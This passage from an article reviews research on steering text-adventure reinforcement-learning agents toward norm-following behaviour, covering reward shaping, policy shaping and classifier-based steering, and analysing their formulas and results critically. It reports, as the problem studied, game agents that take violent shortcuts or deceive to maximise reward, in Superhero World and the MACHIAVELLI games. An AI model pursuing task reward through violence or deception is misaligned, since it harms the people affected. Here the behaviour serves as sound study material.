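The second experiment is more convincing because the researchers deleted every mention of the sink, toilet and shower from the description of the bathroom, so the player couldn't read about them. The objects still worked, and the player had to use all three to make progress. This imitates both an agent that overlooks something and a person who gives directions and doesn't bother to mention that the bathroom has a sink.

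The basic and re-ranking agents performed equally badly, never scoring above 2. Both agents with inferred facts finished the tasks in the bathroom. Q\*BERT learned to do so faster and more consistently. Dambekodi and colleagues attribute this to its wider range of questions, since COMET supplied only facts about what a place or thing has.

The filter explains why inference succeeded where re-ranking failed. Without a shower in its graph, an agent discards "enter shower" before choosing a command, so BERT can't recommend it. Adding a shower to the graph makes the command available, whereas re-ranking can only help the agent choose among commands it already has. Any method that steers an agent by re-weighting its options has the same limit, so one that favours acceptable behaviour can work only if the acceptable option is available.

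The comparison depends on the agent's filter. An agent without it could have proposed "enter shower" despite the missing text, and re-ranking might then have been useful. The deleted objects were also very easy to guess, since nearly every bathroom has them. Dambekodi and colleagues averaged only four runs per agent on a single game, and they left open whether the method would help in fantasy or science fiction settings. There it might sometimes add things that don't exist. A wrong guess in a game usually wastes a turn or two, but a robot that wrongly assumes there is a handrail could do real damage.

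Researchers still use *9:05*, now mostly to test language models that need no separate source of common sense. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes it among 54 games written for human players. *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, an informal test on the personal blog Entropic Thoughts, gave models 40 turns and counted how many milestones they reached from a list. Many of these were milestones that Dambekodi and colleagues had rewarded. Grok 4 reached 86% and Claude 4 Sonnet 80%, with no training on the game beforehand. However, the blogger had tuned the instructions on this game, and six runs of another model ranged from 53% to 86%. Because the game is old, the models may also have seen walkthroughs of it in their training data.

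## Rewarding agents for following norms, 2021 to 2026

The comic-strip paper suggested that a classifier of acceptable behaviour could guide an agent's actions, but it did not test the idea. Al Nahian, Frazier, Harrison and Riedl tested it in small text-based games, with Al Nahian and Frazier again contributing equally. Their paper went online in April 2021, and *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2024.

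Two sources guide each agent in the study: the game's environmental reward, which depends only on progress in the task, and the GG model's rating of how normative each action is. The designer of a post-office robot can therefore reward it for stamping forms without specifying a reward for every courtesy.

The two signals are hard to balance when they are added together. If the normative signal counts for too little, the agent ignores it, and if it counts for too much, the agent behaves well but never finishes its task. A setting in between can produce an agent that does both badly. The researchers therefore tried multiplying the signals.

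### Three worlds with different conflicts

The researchers built three worlds with TextWorld, a toolkit for making text-based games. They kept the language simple, so an agent could recognise a place by its name and contents and choose from a list of available commands.

In Playground World, the agent is on a sports team getting ready for a game. It has to collect and put on its gear, join the team meeting and go out to the playground. It can also help or interrupt its teammates, but neither earns task reward. The task doesn't require bad behaviour, so this world is a basic check in a setting close to the comic.

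In Superhero World, the agent has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. It can beat an informant or do him a favour, and it can shoot the robbers or persuade them to surrender. Both routes complete the task, but the violent one is shorter, so an agent that optimises only for efficiency will choose it.

Clerk World is a small post office with ten forms scattered around it. The agent earns a small reward for each form it stamps and a larger one for finishing. It can also help customers and a coworker, but each time it does, a randomly chosen form loses its reward, so every act of help reduces the task reward the agent can earn.

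### How a judgement changes a choice

The GG model takes sentences as input rather than game commands, so the researchers asked 50 online workers to describe how someone in the agent's role would perform each action. One worker turned "eat carrot" into "He ate the carrot but it was gross." The researchers kept three descriptions per action, and the program picked one at random each time. The GG model gave the description a normative score, N⁺, and a non-normative score, N⁻. The researchers did not train the model further on the games.

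All the agents learn with an actor-critic method, which uses two neural networks. The actor gives each available command a score, and a higher score makes the agent more likely to choose it. The critic estimates how much reward to expect, and training raises the scores of commands that turn out better than expected. A baseline agent learned from task reward alone. The other three used the GG model in different ways:

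- GG-pos: reward = task reward × N⁺
- GG-mix: reward = task reward × (N⁺ − N⁻)
- GG-shaped: new action score = action score × (N⁺ − N⁻)

GG-shaped is a form of policy shaping, like the command re-ranking in *9:05*. Other researchers had developed policy shaping to use human feedback in reinforcement learning. Al Nahian and colleagues used a classifier in place of human feedback and were the first to apply value-aligned policy shaping to this kind of actor-critic agent.

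Suppose the actor gives "beat informant" a score of 2 and "ask informant" a score of 1, and the agent has no other options. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its score, so it asks 27% of the time. If N⁺ − N⁻ is −0.5 for beating and 1.5 for asking, multiplying each score by this difference gives −1 and 1.5, and the agent asks 92% of the time.

This works only because both original scores are positive. Subtracting 3 from each gives −1 for beating and −2 for asking. Without shaping, this would not change the agent's behaviour, because only the gap between the scores matters. With shaping, multiplying by the same judgements gives 0.5 for beating and −3 for asking, and the chance of asking falls to 3%. The formula as printed therefore reverses its effect when an action score is negative, and the published description of the network does not rule out negative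 scores. GG-shaped mostly behaved as intended, so perhaps its scores stayed positive, or the code differs from the formula.

Multiplication also penalises useful actions that are neither polite nor rude. If N⁺ and N⁻ are equal, the action's new score is zero, however important the action is to the task.

The GG-pos and GG-mix agents rarely helped customers in Clerk World. The researchers suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost task reward. By their equations, however, these agents received no direct reward for helping, because the judgement is multiplied by the task reward, which is zero for helping.

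The researchers also tried adding a penalty to the training loss, as Peng and colleagues had done with GPT-2, but agents trained this way generally had trouble converging on a policy.

### Results in each world

In Playground World and Superhero World, all four agents learned to collect the full task reward, so following norms did not stop them from finishing. But in Playground World, about 40% of the actions that GG-pos and GG-shaped took were normative by the researchers' count, while the baseline learned to do without such actions.

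In Superhero World, the baseline favoured the shorter, violent route, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one. GG-shaped also preferred the peaceful route, but less consistently. The researchers noticed that the GG model misjudged some descriptions of peaceful actions, so the same command could move up the agent's ranking at one step and down at another.

The order changed in Clerk World, where the baseline, GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone. GG-shaped helped much more often but scored only about 40% of the highest task score observed. Al Nahian and colleagues concluded that policy shaping works better when good behaviour substantially lowers the task score. They added that a designer could adjust the balance between the two by scaling the GG model's output.

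### The classifier's judgements of game actions

The paper lists the GG model's average judgements for 36 actions in a table. Some of these judgements are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model steers agents toward good behaviour.

| Action | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | +0.163 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | +0.127 |
| Pay attention (in the meeting) | 0.331 | 0.208 | +0.123 |
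| Ignore meeting | 0.320 | 0.190 | +0.130 |
| Ask informant | 0.333 | 0.294 | +0.039 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
| Aid | 0.360 | 0.250 | +0.110 |
| Wait | 0.368 | 0.235 | +0.133 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

*Average judgements from Al Nahian and colleagues; the differences are calculated from them.*

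The model leaned non-normative on only five of the 36 actions: beating the informant and walking in each of the four compass directions. It leaned normative on annoying teammates, and it rated shooting the robbers slightly better than prompting them to surrender. These ratings are normalised averages, not the raw scores in the formulas, so they show the direction of a judgement more reliably than its size, but "go south" should still not be the worst-rated action in the table.

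In Clerk World, the agent has to walk around to find the forms. If the GG model made GG-shaped less likely to walk, some of the lost task score may reflect poor navigation rather than generosity. The researchers note that a fall in task reward late in training did not come from an increase in normative actions.

### Counting, phrasing and chance

The way the researchers counted normative actions adds to the doubt. They labelled the actions needed for the shortest solution as task-oriented and every other available action as normative unless it made the agent fail. Taken literally, this rule makes "annoy teammates" a normative action in Playground World, along with waiting and looking around, so an agent could score as well by wasting time as by helping.

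In Playground World, 40% of GG-pos's actions counted as normative, even though it had no direct incentive to help teammates because helping earns no task reward. The rule might explain this, since some of those actions may have been idle. The Superhero World result is more trustworthy because the researchers compared normative actions with non-normative ones there.

The agents' behaviour also depended on how the descriptions were worded. The researchers trained GG-mix in Superhero World separately with each of the three sets of descriptions, keeping the game and the available actions the same. With two of the sets it strongly preferred normative actions, but with the third it learned a mixture of good and bad ones, because the GG model mislabelled some descriptions.

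All the main results are averages of five training runs per agent in each world. That is probably enough to establish the large gap between GG-shaped and the other agents in Clerk World, but not small differences between methods.

Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledged the sensitivity to wording. They had used crowd workers' descriptions to keep their own phrasing from favouring the result they wanted, and they argued that people's judgements also depend on how an act is described. That is true, but it doesn't justify a system behaving differently when only the description changes. Their stronger reply is that the GG model is only one possible prior, and a better classifier could replace it without changing the rest of the agent.

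They also warned against using models trained in such text worlds in real settings, even ones that the worlds resemble.

### Subtracting a penalty instead of multiplying

Later in 2021, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built a larger test from 25 commercial text adventures, labelling the morally significant events in more than 400,000 lines of source code. They described the three earlier worlds as small-scale, with 12 locations and no objects to interact with. The 25 games have 1,838 locations between them. The remark about objects seems wrong, since the clerk picks up and stamps forms.

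Their agent also used policy shaping, but it subtracted a fixed penalty of 10 from an action's value when a classifier's immorality score exceeded a threshold. This avoids both problems with multiplying. Subtraction lowers a value whether it is positive or negative, and the threshold leaves the values of actions with low scores, such as "go south", unchanged.

The penalty cut the average immorality score per game from 3.13 to 1.90, while progress through the games barely changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. Deducting the penalty from the reward instead lowered the immorality score only to 2.15. When the researchers removed the threshold and used the classifier's raw scores, immorality rose to 2.42 and progress fell to 3.08%.

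Hendrycks and colleagues then replaced the classifier with the games' own labels, and immorality fell to 0.13. Most of the remaining bad behaviour therefore came from the classifier's mistakes, not from policy shaping. This supports the 2021 paper's choice of method and its claim that a better prior would help. But all these agents made less than 4% of the available progress on average, so the tests provide little evidence about the moral conflicts a more capable player would face.

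### Changing the options an agent considers

In the *9:05* study, re-ranking could not help an agent that had no suitable command to choose from. Ammanabrolu, a co-author of that study, took a different approach with Jiang and colleagues in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), changing the commands on offer before the agent began learning the task.

The researchers' agent, GALAD, uses a small language model to suggest commands. They trained this model on records of other text games and gave less weight to commands that Delphi, a large model of moral judgement, classified as bad. The agent therefore receives fewer harmful suggestions, and it can learn the task from the game's reward alone.

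On the same 25 games, GALAD had a harmfulness score of 1.26, compared with 1.48 for the agent that Hendrycks and colleagues built, and it made slightly more progress. Adding policy shaping to GALAD raised the harmfulness score to 1.33. Adding a reward penalty raised it to 1.53 and cut progress from 3.76% to 2.45%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues concluded that shaping makes an agent pursue two competing aims while learning, and that teaching it beforehand what not to do is easier. The comparison isn't quite even, because the shaping versions used a smaller moral model.

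They also checked the labels these tests rely on by having crowd workers read 210 labelled scenes in context. The workers agreed with the good-or-bad label only 67% of the time, so a low harmfulness score is only a rough measure of what people would accept.

### Steering an agent after training

A more recent method leaves the trained agent as it is. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games with labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other conduct. They blended the agent's own probabilities with those from a classifier:

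final probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

If the agent would ask the informant 27% of the time and the classifier gives asking a probability of 93%, an α of 0.5 results in a 60% chance of asking. Mixing probabilities avoids the reversal that multiplying scores can cause. A designer can also change α, or the type of conduct to discourage, without retraining the agent.

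The new method also reduced the agent's points by almost half. An agent trained only to win earned 29.7% of the available points and had a violation score of 162, on a scale where a random player scores 100. With α at 0.5, the violation score fell to about 100 and points fell to 15.6%. An older agent that learned with a moral penalty had a violation score of 106 and kept 27.7% of the points, which seems a much better trade-off overall. But the new method did better against the specific conduct it targeted. When Mujtaba and colleagues set it to reduce deception, the deception score was 79, compared with 98 for the older agent.

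### Separate rewards and explicit norms

Some researchers object to combining task and moral signals. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) criticise an earlier Pac-Man agent that learned to avoid eating ghosts through a reward that mixed game points with moral penalties. They argue that the mixed reward measures neither success nor morality, so it gives no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral.

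Knoks and Slavkovik do not discuss the 2021 paper, but the objection applies to GG-pos and GG-mix, which also combine two standards into one reward. It applies less to GG-shaped, which leaves the task reward unchanged. Knoks and Slavkovik look more favourably on agents with a separate reward for each value, but they point out that a fixed ranking of values is also inadequate, because keeping a promise may matter more than someone's welfare in one situation and less in another.

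In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Alcaraz discusses the 2021 paper alongside GALAD and similar systems. Alcaraz argues that such methods are only as good as the mechanism that judges the agent's behaviour, and that some of them can work only in limited settings because they rely on text. The GG model's table of judgements supports the first criticism.

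Alcaraz's own system stores norms as explicit rules. A reasoning program weighs arguments from different parties, such as the user and the law, to decide whether a rule applies in the current situation. People can inspect why the system flagged an action as a violation, which they can't easily do with a classifier's score. But someone has to write the rules and their exceptions, or extract them from data, and Alcaraz acknowledges that the system would be hard to use in complex real environments.
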